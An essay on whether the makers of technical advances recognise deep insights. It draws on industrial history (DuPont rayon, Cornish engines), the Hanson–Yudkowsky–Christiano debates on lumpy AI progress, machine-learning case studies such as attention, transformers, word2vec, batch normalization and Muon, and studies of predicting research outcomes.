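*The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (Hollander, 1965) uses thirty years of cost records from DuPont's rayon plants. It classes a technical change as minor if people skilled in the work would have expected it to be fairly easy, and as major if they would have expected it to be difficult. At most of the plants, minor changes accounted for more than two-thirds of the savings from new techniques. Difficulty is not quite the same as depth, though, because an easy change can express a general idea and a hack can be difficult.

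Many engineers improved the Cornish pumping engine over several decades. Mine owners in Cornwall measured an engine by its duty, the number of pounds of water it raised by one foot for each bushel of coal. From 1811, a monthly report published the duty and design details of many engines. The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari has described how engineers copied what worked, changed a little, and published the result, mostly without taking out patents. Average duty rose from less than 20 million in 1811 to more than 60 million by the mid-1840s, a threefold gain about as large as the one Watt's engines had achieved over Newcomen's.

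The Cornish engineers did have one larger idea, which was to let high-pressure steam into the cylinder for part of the stroke and leave it to expand for the rest. Watt had patented expansion in 1782, but he used low-pressure steam, with which expansion saves little fuel. The Cornish engineers tripled the duty (the work done per bushel of coal) before the development of thermodynamics allowed anyone to properly explain the gain from expansion.

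Tremblay (1998), in *Informal Thinkering*, found a similar pattern in nine paper mills in Canada and India. Big investments in new equipment explained little of why productivity grew faster in some mills than in others. Sequences of small investments explained more, and so did a steady flow of changes too minor to be recorded as capital spending. But if every mill buys the same big machine, it could help them all a great deal without explaining the differences between them. Tremblay also notes that the small investments were often linked to the large ones.

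That link makes the percentages hard to interpret. Suppose a new process at first costs the same as the old one, and fifty years of adjustments then reduce its cost by 70%. If savings are credited by date, the adjustments get all the credit and the original idea gets none, although without it there would have been nothing to adjust. Hollander himself thought that minor changes would run out without an occasional major one. By Yudkowsky's definition, an idea is an insight partly because it makes such later improvements easier. These studies are therefore good evidence that an idea's first version understates its value, but much weaker evidence that deep ideas don't matter.

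### Two ways of looking back

In the 1960s, two American government agencies paid for studies that tried to trace finished technologies back to the work they came from, and the studies got nearly opposite answers. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight identified 710 events that had contributed to 20 weapon systems. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported in 1967 that 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Two events, or 0.3%, came from research with no practical aim.

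A year later, the National Science Foundation published TRACES, a study that followed five innovations, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, through 341 events. It attributed 70% of the events to research that was not aimed at such products.

Much of the difference comes from how far back each team looked. Project Hindsight mostly stopped at 1945, about twenty years before its report. TRACES went back fifty years and sometimes further, and it found that research without a practical aim was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation. A twenty-year limit would have excluded that peak. The choice of cases probably mattered too, because Project Hindsight's engineers compared new weapons with the models they replaced. That comparison left out whatever the old and new weapons had in common, including most of physics.

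Neither count measures importance well, because each event counts once, whether it is a better seal or a theory of magnetism. Both teams also knew which technologies had succeeded. But together the two studies suggest that people who watch an industry see a stream of small, deliberate improvements because the deep ideas are often already in the textbooks.

### Is progress lumpier in artificial intelligence?

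Hanson returned to the argument about insights in 2018, now in terms of lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. If progress in AI is unusually lumpy, one large advance might put a team far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky had offered as evidence AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and overtook programs that had learned from human games. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

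He then proposed a test using citations. Larger advances get more citations, so in a field with lumpier progress, a few papers should get a bigger share of them. Santo Fortunato and colleagues had just written in *Science* that citation distributions in most fields fall on nearly the same curve once you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Hanson concluded that if machine learning were much lumpier than other fields, it ought to stand out, and he expected that it wouldn't. He proposed checking this on recent machine-learning papers but had not done so.

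A few days later, Hanson added an objection to his own argument. Citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the five best advances in one field improve performance by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%, and those in another by 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000%. If researchers give half their citations to the best advance, a quarter to the next, and so on, the two fields will have identical citation curves. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence.

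Citation curves could look similar in every field because people tend to cite papers that others already cite, whatever the sizes of the underlying advances. The number of papers in a field also limits how many citations any one paper can get. So the similar curves are only weak evidence for Hanson's view. He suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

One of his readers raised a different problem. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and none of them increased its yield alone. Together they took it from zero to about 20 kilotons. The work was spread over thousands of people, but the result came all at once, as it did with aeroplanes crossing the Atlantic. Even if every contribution is small, the outcome can jump suddenly when it depends on a threshold.

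### Did the Wright Flyer matter before it got better?

In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued about this online with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to improve more gradually. One of their examples was the Wright Flyer, the aeroplane of 1903. Christiano said that somebody had to make it a lot better before it was important, and that this was closely related to why so few people had been working on aeroplanes. Where the rewards are larger, more people are already searching, so a small group is less likely to find something big that everyone else has missed.

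Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, asked what this implied about the Wrights. Perhaps they knew an important secret that gave them an edge, or perhaps many people could see that there was something to find but rightly thought it wouldn't make them rich. Christiano answered that the brothers did know some things others didn't, but that making an invention valuable generally takes a lot more work. Yudkowsky agreed that it often does, but he didn't think the work had to take billions of dollars and a whole industry, because sometimes 20 or 200 people are enough.

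The record of earlier inventions supports Christiano on this point. Enos studied 35 well-known products and processes and found an average of 13.6 years between invention and first commercial use. The gap ranged from one year for the refrigerant Freon to 79 for the fluorescent lamp. All 35 eventually succeeded, so the list doesn't show how many inventions never reached commercial use. AI Impacts also argues that first versions tend to be minimal and impractical because such versions are the easiest to get working. Maiman built the first laser partly because his rivals were attempting designs with clearer practical value, which were harder to get right.

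The clearest exception AI Impacts knows of is the nuclear bomb, whose builders had to produce a usable weapon quickly from very scarce material. Christiano regarded it as the outer limit of what was plausible. The bomb took years, tens of billions of today's dollars, and a country that accounted for about a third of the world's munitions spending.

Bensinger's main objection was that none of this history constrains physics. How good the first version of something is depends on how that thing works. If someone in 1800 learned that a totally new kind of physics would one day make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb, they would better predict the first bomb's power by studying that physics, however uncertain, than by collecting facts about steam engines and telescopes. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that if, in field after field, new facts rarely have a large immediate effect,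 there may be a common reason that nobody has identified. He would start with a low probability of such an effect, about 5%, and change it when he learned details that set the case apart.

These positions are closer than they sound, since both men would let a good enough theory override the base rate. Frisch and Peierls had such a theory for the bomb, and projectile mechanics was enough for the missile. The Wright brothers had good reasons to think they had solved the problem of control, but they couldn't use those reasons to predict how soon an aeroplane would be worth buying. By October 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour and cover 24 miles, but they didn't sign a contract to sell an aeroplane until 1908.

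## Did the makers of machine-learning advances know what they had?

Machine-learning researchers leave a fuller record than the Wright brothers did in their letters. They post papers online on known dates, some conferences publish their reviews, and some groups keep logs of their training runs. We can often check what the makers wrote before they knew how widely others would use their work, though the best-known cases are still successes.

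### Attention

In 2014 the newest neural translation systems used two networks. An encoder read a sentence word by word and compressed it into a single fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, was very sceptical that a whole sentence would fit in the list.

He explained how he got around this in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. His first plan used two cursors, one moving through each sentence, but it was too hard to program in the five weeks left of his internship. A cruder version, in which the cursors moved in step, sort of worked. Then he thought of letting the decoder learn where to look, which worked on the first try. The idea came partly from remembering how his eyes went back and forth between two texts in school translation exercises.

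Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, keep a separate list of numbers *h*ⱼ for each word of the source sentence. Before the decoder writes word *i*, it gives every source word a score *e*ᵢⱼ, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

*α*ᵢⱼ = exp(*e*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ᵢₖ)

*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *h*ⱼ

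This raised the English-to-French score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. An established system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.3. Bahdanau's network caught up with it only on sentences without unfamiliar words, and only after longer training.

The three researchers had a testable reason to expect attention to work. If compression was the problem, attention should help most with long sentences, and it did. They were less sure that it would be useful elsewhere. The network has to score every pair of words, and they warned that this "may limit the applicability" of the method to other tasks. A 40-word sentence with a 40-word translation needs 1,600 scores, but comparing a text of 100,000 words with itself takes 10 billion. They were right about the amount of computation, which still matters today, but faster chips made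 the method practical in far more cases than they suggested.

Bahdanau wrote in the email that he "did not have the foresight" to see attention as the basic operation of a whole network. He was writing ten years later, but hindsight bias would have led him to overestimate what he had foreseen. His colleague Kyunghyun Cho recalls sensing immediately that the idea would work, according to SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*. Both memories can be accurate, because expecting the idea to work did not require foreseeing what it would be good for.

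### The transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks, which read one word after another, and built a translator mainly out of attention. Every word gets three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares each word's query with the keys of all the words, and uses the results as weights to average the values:

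Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights, as it did for Bahdanau. The calculation handles all the words of a sentence together, which suits graphics chips, whereas a recurrent network must finish one word before starting the next.

"Attention Is All You Need" reported that the smaller of its two main models scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a group of models that took about 23 times as much computing to train. The paper also applied the design to a second problem, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. With almost no adjustment, the design did better than all but one of the earlier systems in the comparison.

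The Transformer's makers expected it to be useful beyond language, and wrote that they planned to apply it to images, audio and video. According to Wikipedia's article *Attention Is All You Need*, the team had titled an early design document "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks". Uszkoreit (2017) wrote in *Transformer*, a blog post from that August, that the team had already started on images and video. So they recognised that the idea was general within weeks of posting the paper, and probably earlier.

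But they hadn't settled on attention alone. Four days after the transformer paper, seven of its eight authors posted *One Model To Learn Them All*, which described a single network trained on eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition and labelling pictures. The network used convolutions (filters that slide across the input) as well as attention. Far fewer people built on that design, though a reader who judged the two papers by their titles in June 2017 might have expected it to be the more influential one.

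The reviewers understood a good deal too. NeurIPS (2017) published three reviews, and one reviewer, who had spent a lot of time rebuilding the system, called it "the talk of the community" and expected it to affect language research almost immediately. The same reviewer thought that none of the underlying techniques was strikingly novel, and that the achievement was combining them and getting the details right. Neither the paper nor the reviews discussed training one large transformer on ordinary text and then using it for many purposes. OpenAI did this a year later with the first GPT, which it trained on thousands of books and then adapted to a dozen language tasks.

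Noam Shazeer has given two accounts of what he expected from the Transformer, which he helped invent three years before the gated layer he couldn't explain. In the Financial Times article *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, he recalls saying at the start that self-attention would make life much better for all AI researchers. In *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI. Here’s the Inside Story*, Levy reports Shazeer joking that he might have worried more about the order of the authors' names had he known how famous the Transformer paper would become. The two accounts are consistent if he expected researchers everywhere to use the invention but didn't expect it to make its inventors famous.

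### Word2vec

Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues at Google found a fast way to represent words as lists of numbers. A very simple network adjusts each word's list to predict the words nearby, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Some arithmetic on the lists is also meaningful. For example, if you subtract the list for "man" from the list for "king" and add the list for "woman", the closest word is "queen".

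*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) described the first version of word2vec. The first ICLR, now a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the paper from its main programme and showed it as a workshop poster. According to CIIRC, Mikolov's institute in Prague, he said in 2023 that the rejection had made him think about how hard it is for reviewers to predict a paper's impact.

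A second paper made the training faster. Computing the probability of every word in the vocabulary is slow, so a trick called negative sampling trains the network only to tell a real neighbour from a few words drawn at random. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2013, but the published reviews are lukewarm about its ideas. One reviewer called the improvements "somewhat ad-hoc" and complained that the authors didn't explain why negative sampling beat the more principled method it was meant to approximate. Another found the improvements incremental. A third liked the paper but was puzzled that adding word lists gave sensible results.

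Ten years later the paper won the conference's Test of Time award, with more than 40,000 citations. The reviewers were still right that nobody had explained the method. In 2014, about a year after they called it ad hoc, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg supplied much of the explanation. They proved that, under certain conditions, negative sampling compresses a large table recording how much more often each pair of words appears together than it would by chance.

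The makers of word2vec had identified what would matter about it. When reviewers objected that the comparison was unfair because word2vec had trained on up to thirty times more data than its rivals, Mikolov and his colleagues replied that this was the point, because their method was so much faster that it could use much more data. They also mentioned that the word lists had already helped with translation. Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, praised the word2vec paper for a similar strength, which was that it showed the power of learning from large amounts of text. The abstract of Mikolov's first paper makes more modest claims, mostly about accuracy and a training time of less than a day on 1.6 billion words.

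### Batch normalization

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google had an explanation when they introduced batch normalization in 2015, but it was probably the wrong one. Neural networks train on small batches of examples. For each number *x* inside the network, their method takes the mean *μ* and the variance *σ*² over the current batch, and replaces *x* with

*y* = *γ* (*x* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + *ε*) + *β*

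*ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns *γ* and *β*. With normalization, one image-recognition network reached the same accuracy as before in a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that whenever a network's early layers change, the later layers get inputs with a different distribution and have to adapt again. They called this "internal covariate shift", put the term in the paper's title, and argued that normalization helps by reducing it.

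In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested this explanation by bringing the shift back. After each normalization step, they added random noise whose mean and spread changed at every training step. This made the inputs to the layers less stable than in a network without normalization. If Ioffe and Szegedy were right, the noisy network should have trained badly, but it trained almost as fast as one with ordinary batch normalization and much faster than one without.

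Santurkar and colleagues proposed that normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the network's parameters change, so training can take larger steps without overshooting. They proved this in a simplified setting, and researchers still debate how complete the explanation is. Batch normalization has lasted despite that debate, having become standard in image recognition. It also inspired layer normalization, which Vaswani and colleagues used in the transformer.

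Ioffe and Szegedy saw that batch normalization was important, and suggested further uses, such as recurrent networks. If asked in 2015 whether they knew why it worked, they could have given the clear explanation they had published, but that explanation was doubtful. Gay-Lussac's theory of canned food had the same problem. A maker's explanation is good evidence of an insight only after somebody has tried to disprove it, and the decisive experiment on batch normalization could have been done the day the paper appeared.

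### The Bitter Lesson

Researchers can also misjudge which kind of idea is deep. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued this in his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He claimed that seventy years of AI research show that general methods that make use of more computing, by which he meant search and learning, are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

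In each of Sutton's examples, methods built on human knowledge lost to search or learning. Many chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and were dismayed in 1997 when Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of positions. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, systems based on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that learned from data, and in vision, hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes lost to neural networks. He thought that people keep building in expert knowledge because it always helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that progress then levels off.

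If Sutton is right, people in AI have regularly confused hacks with insights. A rule taken from a grandmaster seems deep because it matches how an expert thinks, but it works only for chess, whereas faster search, which seems crude, also works for other games. The satisfaction Sutton describes resembles the false Ahas in the puzzle experiments.

His argument also bears on the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that a mind about as smart as a human might run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, if somebody found the right algorithms. Hanson gave new architectures only a little credit for recent successes, and gave more to cheaper hardware. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn sides with Hanson on this point, and thinks the most important thing about AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, was that its makers programmed it to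 run on graphics chips, so they could train a much larger network in a week.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within days in an essay called *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the winning systems also contain a lot of human knowledge. AlexNet is a convolutional network, so its designers built in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. A network without that fact built in would have needed far more examples to learn it. Deep Blue also fits Sutton's story imperfectly, because its chips judged positions using thousands of chess features that grandmasters helped to tune.

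This objection is serious because it changes what the history shows. If every winner mixes search or learning with expert knowledge, the contest was between different kinds of built-in knowledge, and Sutton needs a way to tell the good kind from the bad before the result is in. Generality isn't quite enough to tell them apart, because convolution is less general than the designs it beat. Sutton also chose his examples knowing who had won. He didn't list general methods that used more and more computing and still disappointed, and by saying "in the end" he set no date by which a method must win. I think his cases are good evidence that AI researchers have overrated ideas that resemble their own thinking, but weaker evidence that anyone could have picked the winners in advance.

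### Gains that depend on size

Most researchers try a new idea on a small model first, because large ones cost too much. This can hide what the idea is worth. Suppose that the error of an old design falls with the amount of computing *C* as *a C*^(−*α*), and the error of a new design falls as *b C*^(−*β*), leaving aside the part of the error that no model can remove. To match the new design, the old one needs more computing by a factor of

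*G* = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*α*) *C*^(*β*/*α* − 1)

If *α* and *β* are equal, the new design saves the same share of computing at every size, and a small test is enough. But suppose, as a made-up example, that *α* is 0.05 and *β* is 0.06. Then *G* grows as *C*^0.2. If the two designs are equally efficient in a student's experiment, the new one will be about 4 times as efficient with a thousand times the computing, about 16 times as efficient with a million times, and only about a quarter as efficient with a thousandth. Such a small difference between the exponents would be hard to notice in a few small runs.

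An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that gain. They removed the main innovations of those years from small models, one at a time, and could account for a factor of less than 10. Other innovations from the literature contributed another factor of less than 10. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before, at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they could explain a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers. The gains from many of the other innovations depended little on size.

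So in 2017 the transformer's makers could measure only a small part of its eventual advantage. This also narrows the disagreement between Sutton and Brooks, because making good use of more computing depends on a design that somebody has to find.

Other changes seem to help in one laboratory but not in others. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one program and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of the changes that did help were either minor or had been developed in that same program. Shazeer's gated layers were among the changes that helped. He worked on the study himself, but the gates have since worked well in many other people's programs.

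*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats Narang's test with 20 newer changes on models of 1.2 billion parameters, about five times the size of Narang's. Only two changes gave a clear improvement after a correction for the number tested. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of those two collapsed in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500, so the failure was probably not bad luck.

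Researchers thought each of the 60 or so changes in these two studies was worth publishing. As a rough base rate for the field, a change reported to improve the transformer usually doesn't help much when somebody else tries it. But neither study could detect a change that helps only in models a hundred times larger.

### Muon

The optimizer Muon is a good case because its makers developed it in public contests with dated records. An optimizer is the rule that decides how to change a network's parameters after each batch of examples. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix. It averages recent gradients into an update matrix that is typically large in a few directions and small in the rest, then makes the update about equally large in all of them.

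Doing this exactly is slow, so Muon repeats a cheap calculation five times. If *s* is the strength of one direction relative to the overall size of the matrix, each round replaces it with

3.4445 *s* − 4.7750 *s*³ + 2.0315 *s*⁵

A direction with strength 1 ends at about 0.70, and one with strength 0.1 ends at about 0.71. Keller Jordan, who led the work, chose the coefficients for speed after finding that the strengths only had to end up roughly equal.

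The contest *modded-nanogpt* asks people to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. The starting time on 28 May 2024 was 45 minutes. On 6 June Jordan reduced it to 31.4 minutes by tuning the learning rate and changing how the model encodes word positions. Muon reduced it to 24.9 minutes on 4 October, and improvements to Muon reduced it to 22.3 minutes a week later. The most interesting run is the one from 4 October, but the record-keepers have no log for it.

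Muon does not stand out in these times. It sped up training by a factor of 1.26 when it first appeared, compared with 1.43 for the June changes. By the autumn of 2025 the record was 2 minutes 20 seconds, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists Muon as one of about a dozen ingredients.

Other signs were better. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the method also cut the record for a contest in recognising small pictures from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds, so it had a second use almost immediately. Theory also supported the method. A few days before the October record, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had posted a paper showing that equalising the directions gives the best step if one limits how much a layer's output can change. Bernstein shares the credit for the record. But researchers had tried related methods in 2015 and 2022 without much effect on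 the field, and many other optimizers had beaten AdamW in a paper and then disappeared.

In December 2024 Jordan published a description of the method. He wrote that he didn't know whether it would work for models with 20 billion parameters or more, whether the calculation could run across a large cluster of chips, or whether it would help only with the first stage of training.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI answered part of this in February 2025. Its researchers trained a model with 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens (word fragments). They had to modify Muon by adding weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters slightly, and adjusting the step size for each matrix (*MuonAll*, 2025). Without weight decay, some parameters grew too large during long training, which a 25-minute run could hardly have revealed. In smaller comparisons,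 Muon needed about half as much computing as AdamW. It gave no clear advantage in fine-tuning a model that someone else had trained with AdamW.

That July, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. At this size the attention scores sometimes grew out of control, so the company added another correction to Muon and called the result MuonClip.

Two months later, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford published a much less favorable comparison, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tested ten optimizers on models of four sizes and carefully tuned each one, including AdamW. Muon and the optimizers most similar to it were the fastest, but their speed-up over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, Muon would have almost no speed advantage in the larger models that matter most. Wen and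 colleagues think that many earlier claims of a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times came from comparing a well-tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned old one.

Shikai Qiu and colleagues replied in December 2025 that Muon's advantage had shrunk because of the training settings. When they scaled the learning rate and weight decay correctly as models grew, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 0.19 to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly vanished when they used the wrong scaling rule. Both groups worked with models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2, and nobody outside the companies has published a careful comparison at that size.

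Developers adopted Muon anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first serious challenger to AdamW in nearly a decade, and names GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with it. Smaller teams use it too. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese language model whose makers first ran a trial on about 25 billion tokens. The gradients in that trial fluctuated less than half as much from step to step as with AdamW alone. Theorists are still working on why Muon does well. For example, *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) analyses training when a few gradients are extremely large. In October 2026 researchers were still publishing variants, such as *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026). The American companies with the strongest models reveal little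 about how they train them, so outsiders can't tell how widely those companies use Muon.

Someone who asked for a reason why Muon worked and a second use for it could have correctly said in October 2024 that it was more than a trick. But several optimizers that nobody uses now would probably have passed the same test, and batch normalization passed it with a doubtful reason. Evidence that Muon would matter for large models came only with Moonshot's run in February 2025, which cost far more than any contest entry. When Jordan said in December 2024 that he didn't know, that was the right answer for the evidence he had. He had already run an inexpensive test by entering Muon in a contest where rivals had every reason to tune the old method well.

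## Can anyone predict which research idea will work before it is tried?

Jordan could test Muon in under half an hour, so he hardly needed to predict how well it would do. Many research ideas take weeks or months to try, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. They call skill at such choices research taste, which includes deciding which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. Since 2025 several groups have measured parts of this skill in people and in language models, mostly by asking them to predict which of several ideas will score best.

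### Two ideas and one guess

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used pairs of ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. A forecaster reads a description of each idea and predicts which scored better on a set of standard benchmarks. The researchers took the ideas and scores from conference papers and removed the results from the descriptions. Both ideas in a pair came from one paper, so the same team had compared them under the same conditions.

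Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who work on language, five for each of five topics. These experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair of ideas. The majority vote in each group of five was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 other pairs and let it look up older papers. The model was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4%, and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. Every test pair contained at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

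Forty-five pairs are not many. If a forecaster's true accuracy is *p*, the 95% margin of error on *n* pairs is about

1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which is 15 percentage points when *p* is one half and *n* is 45. The panels' true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, and the model's from 50% to 77%. The model's lead is seven pairs, or 16 points, and the margin on the difference between two such scores is about 20 points. Because both faced the same pairs, the lead would be convincing if they had disagreed on only nine pairs or fewer, but two forecasters this close to chance probably disagreed on many more. The 45 pairs don't show that the model is better than experts.

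The results limit how accurate each expert could have been. A majority vote among five people magnifies whatever skill they have, as long as they make different mistakes. If each expert had independently been right 60% of the time, the majority would have been right 68% of the time, which is above the plausible range for the majority's accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also report 60.0% accuracy for the best expert on each topic, but this is no sign of skill, because they picked the best experts using the same pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs each, the luckiest would get 69% right on average. The experts sided with their panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% that coin tosses would produce, so they seem to have shared a few opinions that didn't help. Mathematical complexity often misled them when the more mathematical idea was the worse one.

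The 77% figure is much more certain, with a margin of error of about two points, or somewhat more because many pairs share an idea. Some of the model's accuracy comes from surface features of the descriptions. Wen and colleagues tested 289 of these, such as whether an idea was more specialised than its rival. The model was right on 81% of pairs when the feature pointed to the winner and on 69% when it pointed to the loser, so it had learned more than surface features.

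The model had not learned to explain its predictions, though. Training on the results alone raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%, whereas training it to write out its reasoning first left it at 48%. Someone who asked this model about an idea would get a fairly good prediction of the score but no reason why the idea works, and they would need that reason to tell an insight from a hack.

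Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tried this with much smaller models. They built 11,488 pairs from public rankings of language-processing methods and kept 869 for testing. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics chip, was right on 77.1% of the test pairs. GPT-5, without training on such pairs, was right on 61.1%. The trained model was right on 71% of pairs with fairly close scores and about 85% of pairs with scores further apart.

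GPT-5 answered each question twice, with the two ideas in either order, and got credit only if it chose the right idea both times. A model that guesses at random each time would score 25% under this rule, not 50%, so GPT-5's 61% is better than it looks. Wen and colleagues scored their models the same way, but described untrained models, which scored around 50%, as no better than chance. That may be too harsh.

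Mule and colleagues put ideas from the same years into both the training and the test pairs, so the small model's 77% is not quite a forecast. The model could learn which kinds of method were winning at the time. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, with results from 2024 or later, it was right only 46% of the time, about the same as GPT-5. One version did better, scoring 67.5% on the test pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected. It often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods do tend to win such rankings, but being newer has little to do with an idea's merits.

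### What judges change their minds about

Published ideas have already passed their makers' own tests. Testing how well people judge untried ideas requires carrying those ideas out, whatever the judges thought of them. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to each carry out a randomly assigned idea for a new way of prompting language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper about their results. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the method itself.

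Expert judges had scored the ideas in an earlier study. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects on the same ten-point scales, without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
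| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The judges had clearly preferred the AI's ideas, but that preference disappeared once the projects had results. The human ideas then scored slightly higher, though with so few projects that difference could be chance. The AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, and the difference between those drops is statistically significant on all four scales.

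The judges may still have misjudged individual human ideas, even though three of those averages barely moved, because averages can stay the same while the ideas change rank. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after it was tried, and the AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated somewhat less exciting afterwards. Some of this is noise, since reviewers disagree about finished papers too, but a score given beforehand was still a poor guide to any particular project.

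The judges' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, many assumed that the method would work and considered how interesting that would be. One wrote that an idea would be worth publishing at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Afterwards, nearly everyone discussed how well the method had worked. Reviewers also noticed problems that the first judges had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with older methods and the large amount of computing required. Six AI proposals had called for studies with native speakers or other experts. These plans impressed the judges, but the researchers replaced the studies with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six ideas did not change the result.

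None of these judges had come up with the ideas they judged. The researchers carried out other people's ideas from written descriptions, so they lacked anything the original author knew but didn't write down. The experiment by Si and colleagues measures how well a stranger can judge an idea from a proposal, which is closer to a funder's position than an inventor's. Authors who ranked their own finished papers did better than chance, but they had already seen their results.

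Wen and colleagues used the same projects to test their trained model on unpublished work. They paired each new method with the standard one it was meant to beat, which gave 33 pairs without a tie. The model picked the better method in 21 of them, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

### Agreeing with experts

Most ideas never get a hundred-hour trial, so some tests instead compare a model's judgments with those of experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research, where results are often hard to score. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to rate them. Four people rated each proposal.

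Baig and colleagues found that two researchers comparing the same two proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After researchers discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them, their agreement with researchers outside the pair was no better, at 49%. It rose to 68% only among revised ratings in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

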